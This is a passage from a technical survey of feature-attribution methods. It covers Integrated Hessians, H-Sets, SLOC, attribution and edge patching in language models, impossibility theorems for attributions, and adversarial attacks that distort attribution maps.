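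According to the paper's main text, Integrated Hessians outperformed every other method on all five kinds of interaction in simulated data with 10 features and 20 known interactions. In the caption of the main plot, that claim excludes an interaction index based on Shapley values and estimated by sampling. That index takes far more computation, and would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features.

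Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extend the idea to three or more features by treating attribution as an operation that turns one function into another and can be repeated any number of times. Applying it twice gives Integrated Hessians, and applying it three times gives a number for every triple of features. Summing over one index gives the attributions of the next lower order. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, all terms that involve more than one feature are zero.

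They trained a Gaussian process on 500 noisy samples of

$$3x_1x_2x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_5x_6 + x_6x_7x_8$$

and recovered the right pattern of pairs and triples. The sizes still need care, because the repeated splitting continues. With a zero baseline, three rounds divide a product of three features equally among 27 ordered triples, and only six of those contain all three features. Less than a quarter of a pure three-way interaction therefore appears under the triple that produced it.

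Butler and colleagues also explained a model of house prices in Taipei. For three randomly chosen houses, the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude appeared to act jointly. The model passes a quadratic function of the inputs through a curved link function. The link function makes features interact even when the quadratic function only adds their effects, so some of the joint effect may come from the output scale.

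### Scoring groups of pixels

Images have too many pairs of pixels to compute a full table of interactions, so *H-Sets* computes only a few rows of the Hessian. It first divides the image into regions with a segmentation model. Within a region, it starts a set with the pixel that has the highest integrated-gradients attribution and computes that pixel's row of the Hessian at the input. Pixels whose entries in that row exceed a threshold join the set, and the search continues from them. A set can have up to 2,000 pixels, and the explanation consists of five sets.

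To score a set, the method takes the slope of the output in the direction in which only that set moves from baseline to input. It averages the absolute value of this slope along the usual path and adds up the results for randomly sampled subsets of the set. The faithfulness test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours and measures how much the prediction suffers, so higher scores are better. These are the results for 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, including the additional comparison with DeepLIFT in the supplement to *H-Sets*:

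| Network | Integrated gradients | Archipelago | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.431 | 0.34 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.224 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.425 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.348 | 0.37 |

H-Sets beats integrated gradients on all four ImageNet networks, and by 0.02 to 0.05 on a dataset of bird photographs. But DeepLIFT, which scores features one at a time, beats H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet networks, so the benefit of looking for interactions is less clear than it appears from the main comparison. H-Sets is also much slower, taking about 24 seconds per image on VGG16, compared with 0.13 seconds for integrated gradients.

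The theory behind the scores is weaker than the paper claims. The paper states that the scores of the sets sum to at most $F(x) - F(x')$, but this can't hold in general because the scores use absolute values. For $F = x_1 - x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the difference is 0, but the set containing only $x_1$ gets a positive score. A high score also doesn't imply an interaction, since two features that the model adds together get a positive score as a pair. Redundancy never causes pixels to join a set, because a Hessian entry must be above a positive threshold and the entries for redundant pixels are negative.

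Archipelago scores a group of features by its insertion effect, so the score has no insertion error. However, the groups' scores needn't add up to the total change in the model's output.

### Fitting attributions to subsets

Instead of correcting attributions afterwards, one can choose them so that their partial sums match measured effects. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, in *Soft Local Completeness*, argue that completeness for the whole image is too weak a requirement, because one can rescale any map to meet it, even a map that gives every pixel the same value. They ask for approximate completeness on many parts of the image at once. Their method, SLOC, draws random sets of image patches, blacks out everything else and records the insertion effect of each set. It then looks for attributions $a_i$ that make

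$$\frac{1}{|S|}\Big(I_S - \sum_{i\in S} a_i\Big)^2$$

small on average over the sets, with added penalties for large values and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The paper calls the quantity in brackets the completeness gap. It is the subset error for insertion, and has nothing to do with the numerical error of an integral. SLOC needs no gradients of the network, only its outputs.

The running example shows what this choice involves. Leave out the penalties and give all three non-empty sets equal weight:

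| Fitted to | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| insertion effects | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| deletion effects | 6.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| integrated gradients, for comparison | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Fitting to insertion effects halves the insertion error of each feature, from 3 to 1.5, but the attributions then sum to 3 less than the total. Haddad and colleagues don't claim that the final map is complete. They don't fit to deletion effects, but a user could predict those with the same formula. For any quadratic function, the average of the two fits is exactly integrated gradients, because the fit depends linearly on the measured effects and the integrated gradients attribution of every set is the midpoint of its insertion and deletion effects.

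On 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the DenseNet201 network, SLOC scored 60.5 on an insertion test, against 44.1 for integrated gradients and 58.0 for Grad-CAM. On a deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 9.1, against 11.2 for integrated gradients and 13.0 for Grad-CAM. Like Greedy PIG, SLOC optimises something similar to the insertion test, but it also did best on the deletion test, which it doesn't directly optimise.

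FunnyBirds, a benchmark whose images have removable parts such as beaks and wings, gives more independent evidence. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an image unfamiliar to the network. On ResNet50, SLOC scored 0.78, integrated gradients 0.63 and the best of the other methods 0.73. On a vision transformer, SLOC led by only 0.88 to 0.87. SLOC did worse on a test of how well the maps match the outlines of objects, classifying 77% of pixels correctly, compared with 79% for integrated gradients and 82% for the best method. Haddad and colleagues argue that a network may recognise an object from a small part of it, in which case a faithful map shouldn't cover the whole object.

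## Attributing to components inside language models

Integrated gradients can also attribute a language model's output to the activations of its internal components, such as attention heads or neurons. The baseline is the same component's activation on a contrasting prompt. Users usually want to know how replacing a component's activation would change the output, which they can measure by replacing it and rerunning the model. Gradients let them estimate this without a separate run for every component. A single gradient is a useful first filter, though it can be badly wrong for some components. Averaging gradients along a path helps to find sets of components that together reproduce a behaviour, but it doesn't reliably bring the scores closer to the measured effects of replacing components one at a time.

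### Replacing one activation

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a standard test. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The contrasting prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes Mary and John about equally likely. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* favours such scores because most effects of replacing activations are roughly linear and additive in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold.

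Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original (clean) prompt, $a'$ its activation on the contrasting (corrupted) prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$. Activation patching runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces $a$ with $a'$, and recomputes the later layers. The resulting drop in the score is the component's deletion effect. Putting $a$ into the corrupted run measures the component's insertion effect.

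Because the baseline comes from a real prompt, the activations in different layers are consistent with each other. Average activations generally aren't, because a layer given the average of its inputs need not produce the average of its outputs. Setting a component's activations to zero can break the model even when the component is unimportant.

Patching takes one forward pass per component for each pair of prompts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating the change in the score $M$ as $\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give this estimate for every component.

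### The error of a single gradient

Attribution patching, like one-step integrated gradients, is a first-order Taylor expansion, here in the activation of a single component. For a small change $\delta$ in that activation, the error is about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ contains only second derivatives with respect to the same activation. Doubling $\delta$ therefore doubles the estimate and roughly quadruples the error.

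If we treat the two features of the running example as components and the input as the clean prompt, a single gradient predicts their deletion effects, 8 and 6, exactly, while integrated gradients gives 5 and 3. The interaction between the components causes no error in the gradient's predictions because the output is linear in each component when the other stays at its clean value. One gradient can therefore predict the effect of replacing a single component better than the exact integral does.

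The estimate fails badly when attention is saturated. An attention head weights earlier tokens with a softmax over scores, each of which is the dot product of a query and a key. If only one key changes, that token's weight is a sigmoid of its score relative to the other tokens. Suppose this relative score is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from almost 1 to 0.5, but the slope at 10 predicts a fall of only 0.00045, about 1,100 times too small. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 0.0027, still about 180 times too small. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched key or query and using the gradient only for the computation that follows. For all keys and queries together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

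Layer normalisation causes a similar error when the patch is large. It divides a vector of activations by a measure of its size, so later layers receive mainly its direction. For example, suppose $M(a) = a_1/\|a\|$ and the patch replaces $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$. The score falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $(1,0)$ is zero, and so is the estimate. If the software treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass, the gradient becomes $(1,0)$ and the estimate is −1, which matches the true change. Kramár and colleagues report that Nanda recommends this. They think it would help most with patches to the whole residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Patching a single head usually changes that sum too little to affect the divisor much.

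Cancellation is another source of error. A component can affect the output directly and also through later components. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05, and overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% makes the estimated total twenty times too small. To address this, GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. Of the three missed neurons that GradDrop helped most in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*.

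Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that a neuron's own activation function predicts the error poorly. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, the correlation between the two was 0.04, and correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%. This is consistent with the softmax fix, which applies to keys and queries and recomputes the nonlinearity instead of using its curvature, whereas Zhang and Wang study the outputs of heads and MLP activations.

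One proposed warning sign is the ratio of half of $|\delta^\top H\delta|$ to the absolute value of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

A component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so one can also patch a single connection, or edge, by replacing only what one component contributes to another's input. GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy estimate the effect of patching each edge, using two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them together. This method is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

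Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replace its single gradient with an average. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ the outputs of component $u$, and $L$ the negative of the score. The edge from $u$ to $v$ gets

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac km(e-e')\right),$$

where $\nabla_v$ is the gradient at the input of $v$. Their method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

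1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's output.
2. Feed in $m$ blends of the two sets of embeddings, and compute the gradient at every component's input for each blend.
3. Average the gradients and multiply by the stored differences to score all the edges.
4. Build a circuit, meaning a small set of edges meant to explain the behaviour. Start at the output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score that leads into a component already in the circuit.
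5. Run the model on clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit corrupted.

The last step measures faithfulness, the share of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores that the circuit recovers. It equals the insertion effect of the circuit's edges divided by that difference.

Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which takes five forward and backward passes plus a pass on the corrupted prompt, compared with 32,491 forward passes to patch every edge. Input attributions in language models took hundreds of steps, but here circuits found with three steps were about as faithful as those found with 50. This may be because the clean and corrupted prompts are closer together than a prompt and an empty baseline. Choosing edges also doesn't require accurate scores.

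EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence from the model's clean output as its loss. The gradient of this loss is zero at the clean prompt, so plain EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

With so few steps, it matters where the gradients are evaluated. Averaging only the clean and corrupted gradients, which is the trapezoid rule with one interval, did about as well as five-step EAP-IG on five of six tasks. It also did better than two-step EAP-IG, which doesn't use the corrupted end. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the sum with the corrupted end but not the clean one, while *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints. Scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable even when both use the same $m$.

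### Blending prompts or activations

Unlike integrated gradients on the embeddings, EAP-IG's scores for internal components need not satisfy completeness. (In work on circuits, "completeness" usually means that no important component is missing, which is a different property.)

Blending the prompts moves a hidden activation $a(\alpha)$ at a varying speed, often along a curve. An exact path integral would multiply the gradient at each point by the activation's velocity there. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the overall change instead, and in general

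$$\int_0^1 \nabla_a M\cdot\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\neq\; \big(a(1)-a(0)\big)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_a M\,d\alpha .$$

Suppose one hidden component computes $a = x^2$ and the score is $a^2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the score rises by 1, all of it through this component. Multiplying the change in $a$ by the average gradient of the score with respect to $a$ as $x$ is interpolated gives $1\cdot\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 2/3$, and using more steps does not remove the error. Interpolating $a$ directly from 0 to 1 gives $\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1$.

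Hanna and colleagues describe a variant by Marks and colleagues that blends activations one sublayer at a time, for example all the attention heads in a layer. Marks and colleagues developed it for learned features, directions in activation space that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a layer. The variants for scoring components differ as follows:

| What moves from corrupted to clean | Gradient evaluations | Sum of the exact scores |
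|---|---|---|
| the prompt's embeddings | $m$ | no fixed total for internal components |
| one sublayer's activations | $m$ per sublayer | effect of patching that sublayer |
| one component's activation | $m$ per component | effect of patching that component |

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the running example are heads in the same layer, blending both at once gives them scores of 5 and 3, which add up to the effect of patching both. Blending each head separately gives 8 and 6, their individual patching effects. Neither variant makes the scores from all layers add up to the total change, because successive layers pass on the same influence and each gets credit for it.

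With five steps, activation blending in GPT-2 small takes 125 gradient evaluations, compared with 5 for prompt blending, because the embeddings, 12 attention blocks and 12 MLPs are each blended separately. Hanna and colleagues found that the extra evaluations did not make circuits more faithful overall. Reporting a head's percentage of the effect still requires activation blending, because scores from blended prompts do not add up to a fixed total.

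### Comparisons with real interventions

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from EAP, EAP-IG and measured edge effects on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. The gap in faithfulness was about 0.1 when the model had to complete a date range with a later year, and at least 0.2 when it had to name a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. On IOI, faithfulness levelled off at 0.6 for both gradient methods but passed 0.8 for circuits built from measured effects. EAP-IG was also more faithful than EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, where patching every edge would have taken too much compute.

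EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the measured effects on every task, higher than EAP's. But their average error wasn't consistently smaller than EAP's, and they matched the measured ranking better only among roughly the top 50 edges, and worse across all edges. This is less surprising given the running example, where adding steps moves the scores away from the single-patch effects of 8 and 6.

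Measured effects don't always produce the best circuits. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports CMD, the area between a circuit's faithfulness curve and 1 as the circuit grows. A score of 0 is best, and random edges score about 0.7.

| Edge scores from | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
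| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Redundancy may explain the poor scores for patching. Patching measures each edge's effect with everything else clean, but the faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit. If two heads do the same job, patching either one alone changes nothing, so a circuit built from these effects can leave out both. Gradients along the path can still assign some attribution to both heads.

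According to the paper, CMD is flawed because it penalises methods that correctly find components with negative effects. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) also reports CPR, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes as the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. On *MIB*'s private test set, EAP-IG with blended prompts beat EAP in nine of eleven task-model combinations.

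Zhang and Wang tested estimates for single components, mostly heads. They compared one gradient with integrated gradients along each component's own activation change, and with a correction that adds $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. The correction can also work in five smaller steps. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects:

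| Model and task | One gradient | Hessian, 1 step | Hessian, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

In GPT-2, attribution patching ranked one attention head that detects repeated tokens 27th, although its measured effect was the 7th largest. The Hessian correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, however, a single correction step overshot and doubled the error.

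The large remaining errors are puzzling because only one component changes in this experiment, so by completeness both multi-step methods should converge to the patching effect. On Gemma-2-2B the two methods agree to within 0.1 points, but both miss the measured effects by about 41%. On Pythia-410M, increasing integrated gradients from 10 to 35 steps didn't reduce the error. Too few steps can't easily explain these errors, so the gradients and the interventions may have measured slightly different changes.

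Newer replacements for the gradient or the path have had mixed results. *RelP* (2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from a relevance-propagation method. Across eight models, it approximated activation patching more accurately than gradients did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. EAP-GP changes the path to avoid saturation, but *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that it did much worse than EAP-IG on IOI. The areas under its faithfulness curves were −0.97 and −0.70 for two models, compared with 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG.

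Gradient scores are also noisier. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that EAP scores vary more between inputs, relative to their mean, than measured edge effects do. Averages of EAP scores therefore need more prompts to reach the same relative precision.

### When to patch directly

Patching a single component gives its exact effect in one forward pass, which takes less compute than integrating. One step of the Hessian correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-step integrated gradients for every head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more. They suggest applying the Hessian correction only to flagged components, but by these counts, patching those components would take less compute and leave no approximation error.

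Direct patching also works well for whole layers, because there are few of them and the linear estimate is less reliable for large patches. *Attribution Patching* likewise describes direct patching as practical for small models and coarse patches.

When there are many small components, it makes sense to combine gradient estimates with patching. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their gradient estimates, then patch them in order from the top. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this found the most important components with less computation than any gradient-free method they tried. Patching the top-ranked components reveals false positives, but it can miss important components whose gradient estimates were too low. To limit this risk, they also patch random subsets of the remaining components and compute an upper confidence bound on the largest effect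 they could have missed.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact measurements of some components to correct the estimates for the others. On a single prompt, the errors of many components share a sign. The paper's method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample, adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate, and uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has up to 14,336 neurons in a layer, this cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

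Which approach is faster depends on the task. On IOI, bringing the total error below 1% of the total effect took 2,416 direct measurements and 16.4 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, it took 32 direct measurements and 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for Guided-AP. Corrections learned on earlier prompts are riskier. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5 on IOI.

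Gradients save the most computation when scoring edges, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, while one backward pass is still enough to score them all. The saving is less clear for sparse autoencoder features. A layer can have many thousands of them, but Kramár and colleagues cite examples with only 10 to 20 active per token for every 500 neurons, which can leave few enough on a single prompt to patch one by one.

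## Testing whether an attribution supports a conclusion about the model

People often use attributions to answer questions such as whether a higher income would raise a credit score or whether a network relies on the watermark in an X-ray. Attributions alone can't settle such questions in general, because networks that behave in opposite ways near the input can have the same attributions. A bound on the Hessian along the path makes some conclusions safe. Bounding the Hessian also limits how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. For most claims, the best test is to change the input in the way the claim describes and run the network again.

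### Two models with the same attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022 preprint, later published in PNAS) examines what attributions reveal about a model's behaviour when one feature moves a short distance from its input value. Its questions include whether to raise or lower the feature to get a higher output, which the paper calls recourse, and whether the output responds to the feature at all.

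Take a single feature with baseline 0 and input 1, and compare the models

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x) = \tfrac{11}{9}x - \tfrac{20}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9).$$

The model $h$ rises to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls with slope −1, so it equals 1 at the input, $x = 1$. Both $f$ and $h$ go from 0 to 1, so by completeness both attributions are 1. But raising $x$ to 1.1 raises $f$ by 0.1 and lowers $h$ by 0.1. A model that rises to 1 at $x = 0.9$ and then stays flat also has an attribution of 1, though small changes to the input don't change its output.

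With one feature, the attribution is the difference between the model's values at the input and the baseline. The model's behaviour near the input doesn't limit its value at the baseline, so the same local behaviour is compatible with any attribution. With several features, the construction uses a sum of one-feature functions. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if each feature's attribution in such a sum depends only on that feature's own term, a condition that combines the linearity axiom with sensitivity (b). By completeness, each attribution then equals the change in that feature's term between the baseline and the input. The argument therefore applies to both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

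The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that have the chosen behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output. The test looks only at the attributions $a$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $p(a)$. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among models for which it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among models for which it is false. Because a model of each kind can have the same attributions $a$, specificity is at most $1 - p(a)$ and sensitivity is at most $p(a)$. Hence

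$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives exactly 1, so in this sense the attributions are no better than guessing. But this result concerns the worst models in the class. It doesn't imply that attributions mislead half the time on networks people train in practice, which may rarely bend the way $h$ does.

One of their results does concern an average over models. For $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the attribution and the slope at the input have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. Their proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baselines average to zero. With $n = 2$ and the two baselines −0.8 and 0.8, the signs differ for about 31% of models. With the single baseline 0.8, which satisfies their stated conditions, the signs differ for only 2% of models.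 With the usual baseline of 0, the signs differ for 15%.

### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, including ones on credit approvals and the age of abalone, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and took 20 test inputs. To find the networks' true behaviour, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the output at 20 values. For images, they varied only a sample of ten pixels.

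Each method was scored by its trade-off between true and false positives as the attribution threshold varied. Integrated gradients with 20 steps and Shapley values performed close to chance in almost all cases. On tabular data, the plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance.

The recourse test has a flaw that makes integrated gradients look worse on tabular data. The test predicts that raising a feature will raise the output if the feature's attribution is above a threshold. But the attribution contains the factor $\Delta_i$, which is negative when the feature is below its baseline. For the model $f(x) = x$ with baseline 0 and input −1, the attribution is −1, although raising $x$ raises the output. The experiments used two baselines. One was the mean of each feature, which many feature values fall below. The other was the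 minimum, which no values fall below, and it generally gave better results. Dividing each attribution by $\Delta_i$ before applying the threshold would remove the problem. The flaw doesn't affect the theorem, which allows any use of the attributions.

### What a limit on curvature adds

Dividing the attribution of feature $i$ by $\Delta_i$ gives the average slope along the path. The slope at the input can differ from this average only if the gradient changes on the way:

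$$\left|\,\partial_i F(x) - \frac{\mathrm{IG}_i}{\Delta_i}\right| \le \tfrac12 \max|(H\Delta)_i| .$$

This is the error bound for a one-step sum, divided by $|\Delta_i|$. If the average slope is larger in absolute value than the right side, it must have the same sign as the slope at the input. In the running example, $F = x_1x_2 + x_1$ at $(2,3)$, the average slope for $x_1$ is 2.5 and the bound is 1.5, so the slope at the input, which is actually 4, must lie between 1 and 4.

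Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem holds even if every model in the class has a bounded slope, because piecewise linear functions can change slope abruptly at kinks. A limit on curvature rules out these abrupt changes. A smooth function that has an average slope of 1 between 0 and 1 but ends with a slope of −1, as $h$ does, needs a second derivative of at least 4 in magnitude somewhere in that interval.

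Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar condition for the plain gradient in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They take all the functions in a class that match the model's prediction at the input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning less able to fit random noise. By this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model has small gradients and low curvature.

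This seems to contradict a proposition by Bilodeau and colleagues, which states that the gradient is always enough to determine whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. The proposition uses one neighbourhood size for every model in the class, but its proof chooses a size for each model. No single size works for all differentiable functions, because a function can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it. A version of the claim holds if curvature is at most $L$. The gradient is then enough to distinguish models whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ from those whose output changes by at most half as much, provided $\delta \le \varepsilon/(2L)$.

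Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such limits on curvature, or report explanations that hold throughout a region instead of at a single point. They find it hard to see how local explanations could otherwise satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers explanations of individual decisions. But for large networks, provable curvature limits are usually far too loose for this purpose.

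*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) offers another reply, which gives up completeness. It first defines attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then adds up such functions to approximate the model. With one natural choice of boxes, a feature's attribution is the average output over all values of the other features. For the running example on the unit square, the attributions at $(1,1)$ are 1.5 and 1, which sum to 2.5, while the output is 2.

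Their argument against the old axioms is that completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) force any method to resemble gradient times $\Delta$, up to a remainder that grows with the Hessian. The theorem needs a further assumption, that two models with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal attributions. Integrated gradients violates it. Take the ripple

$$r(x_1, x_2) = 0.01\,\sin\big(100(x_1 - x_2)\big),$$

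which never exceeds 0.01. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ its gradient is $(1, -1)$ throughout, so the attributions are 1 and −1. Adding $r$ to a model hardly changes any prediction but shifts two attributions by 1. For integrated gradients, the resemblance to gradient times $\Delta$ follows instead from the curvature inequality above.

Asking about groups of features instead of single features also helps. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for group attributions.

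### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then evaluating the model at the relevant inputs. Suppose the question is whether the output changes at all when a feature rises by up to $\delta$. If the output changes by $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that interval and its slope never exceeds $K$, it differs from its starting value over a stretch of length at least $\varepsilon/K$. Querying the model at points $\varepsilon/K$ apart will therefore detect the change. With $K = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries are enough.

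The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing only the effect of removing the whole watermark takes one query.

### How attributions change with the input

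A conclusion drawn from one photograph is of little use if an almost identical photograph leads to a different one. To see what controls this, differentiate the attribution of feature $i$ with respect to the input value of feature $j$. The input appears both in the factor $\Delta_i$ and inside the integral, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_j} = \mathbf{1}_{i=j}\int_0^1 \partial_i F(x' + \alpha\Delta)\, d\alpha \;+\; \Delta_i \int_0^1 \alpha\, H_{ij}(x' + \alpha\Delta)\, d\alpha .$$

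The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{i=j}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same feature and 0 otherwise. The factor $\alpha$ appears because moving the input by some amount moves the point at $\alpha$ by only $\alpha$ times that amount. Curvature near the input therefore has more weight than curvature near the baseline.

Call the table of these derivatives $J$. In the running example,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

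The columns sum to 4 and 2, the components of the gradient at the input. Completeness requires this because the attributions must add up to the output both before and after the input changes. Since completeness constrains only their sum, the attributions can change while the output stays the same. For example, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 and lowering $x_2$ by 0.2 changes the output only from 8 to 7.98, while the attributions go from 5 and 3 to 5.04 and 2.94.

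If the spectral norm of the Hessian is at most $L$ and $\bar g$ is the average gradient on the path, then the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a small change in the input is at most

$$\max_i |\bar g_i| + \tfrac12 L \max_i |\Delta_i| .$$

For a larger change, the limits have to hold on every path between the baseline and the inputs along the way.

### Attacks on attributions

An attacker can search for the small change that disrupts the attributions most. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, credit Ghorbani and colleagues with showing that minor changes to an image can substantially alter its attributions without changing the prediction. Later attacks made the heat map show an arbitrary pattern.

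The ripple shows how this is possible. At $(1,1)$ its attributions are 1 and −1. Raising $x_2$ by $\pi/100 \approx 0.031$ leaves the output at 0, but the slope with respect to $x_1$ goes from 1 to −1 along the new path and averages zero, so both attributions become 0. The Hessian is zero everywhere on the original path and very large just beside it, so measuring curvature only on that path would not reveal this sensitivity.

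An attack can change the model instead of the input, for example by adding the ripple to an existing network. Lin and colleagues attribute such attacks to the fact that training doesn't fully determine a network's gradients. Methods that remove features and compare outputs are less affected by small changes in the model's output. If no output changes by more than 0.01, a Shapley value computed with the same baseline can change by at most 0.02. But someone can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from these methods by changing how the model behaves on the unrealistic inputs that removing features creates.

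Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, tested how well training can protect attributions from attack. They attacked integrated gradients with 200 optimisation steps and compared how the attributions ranked the pixels before and after. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. On handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.05 reduced the correlation to 0.18 for a network trained only to resist attacks on its predictions, and to 0.45 for one also trained to keep its attributions stable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 0.1, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.69 respectively.

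### Smoothing and curvature penalties

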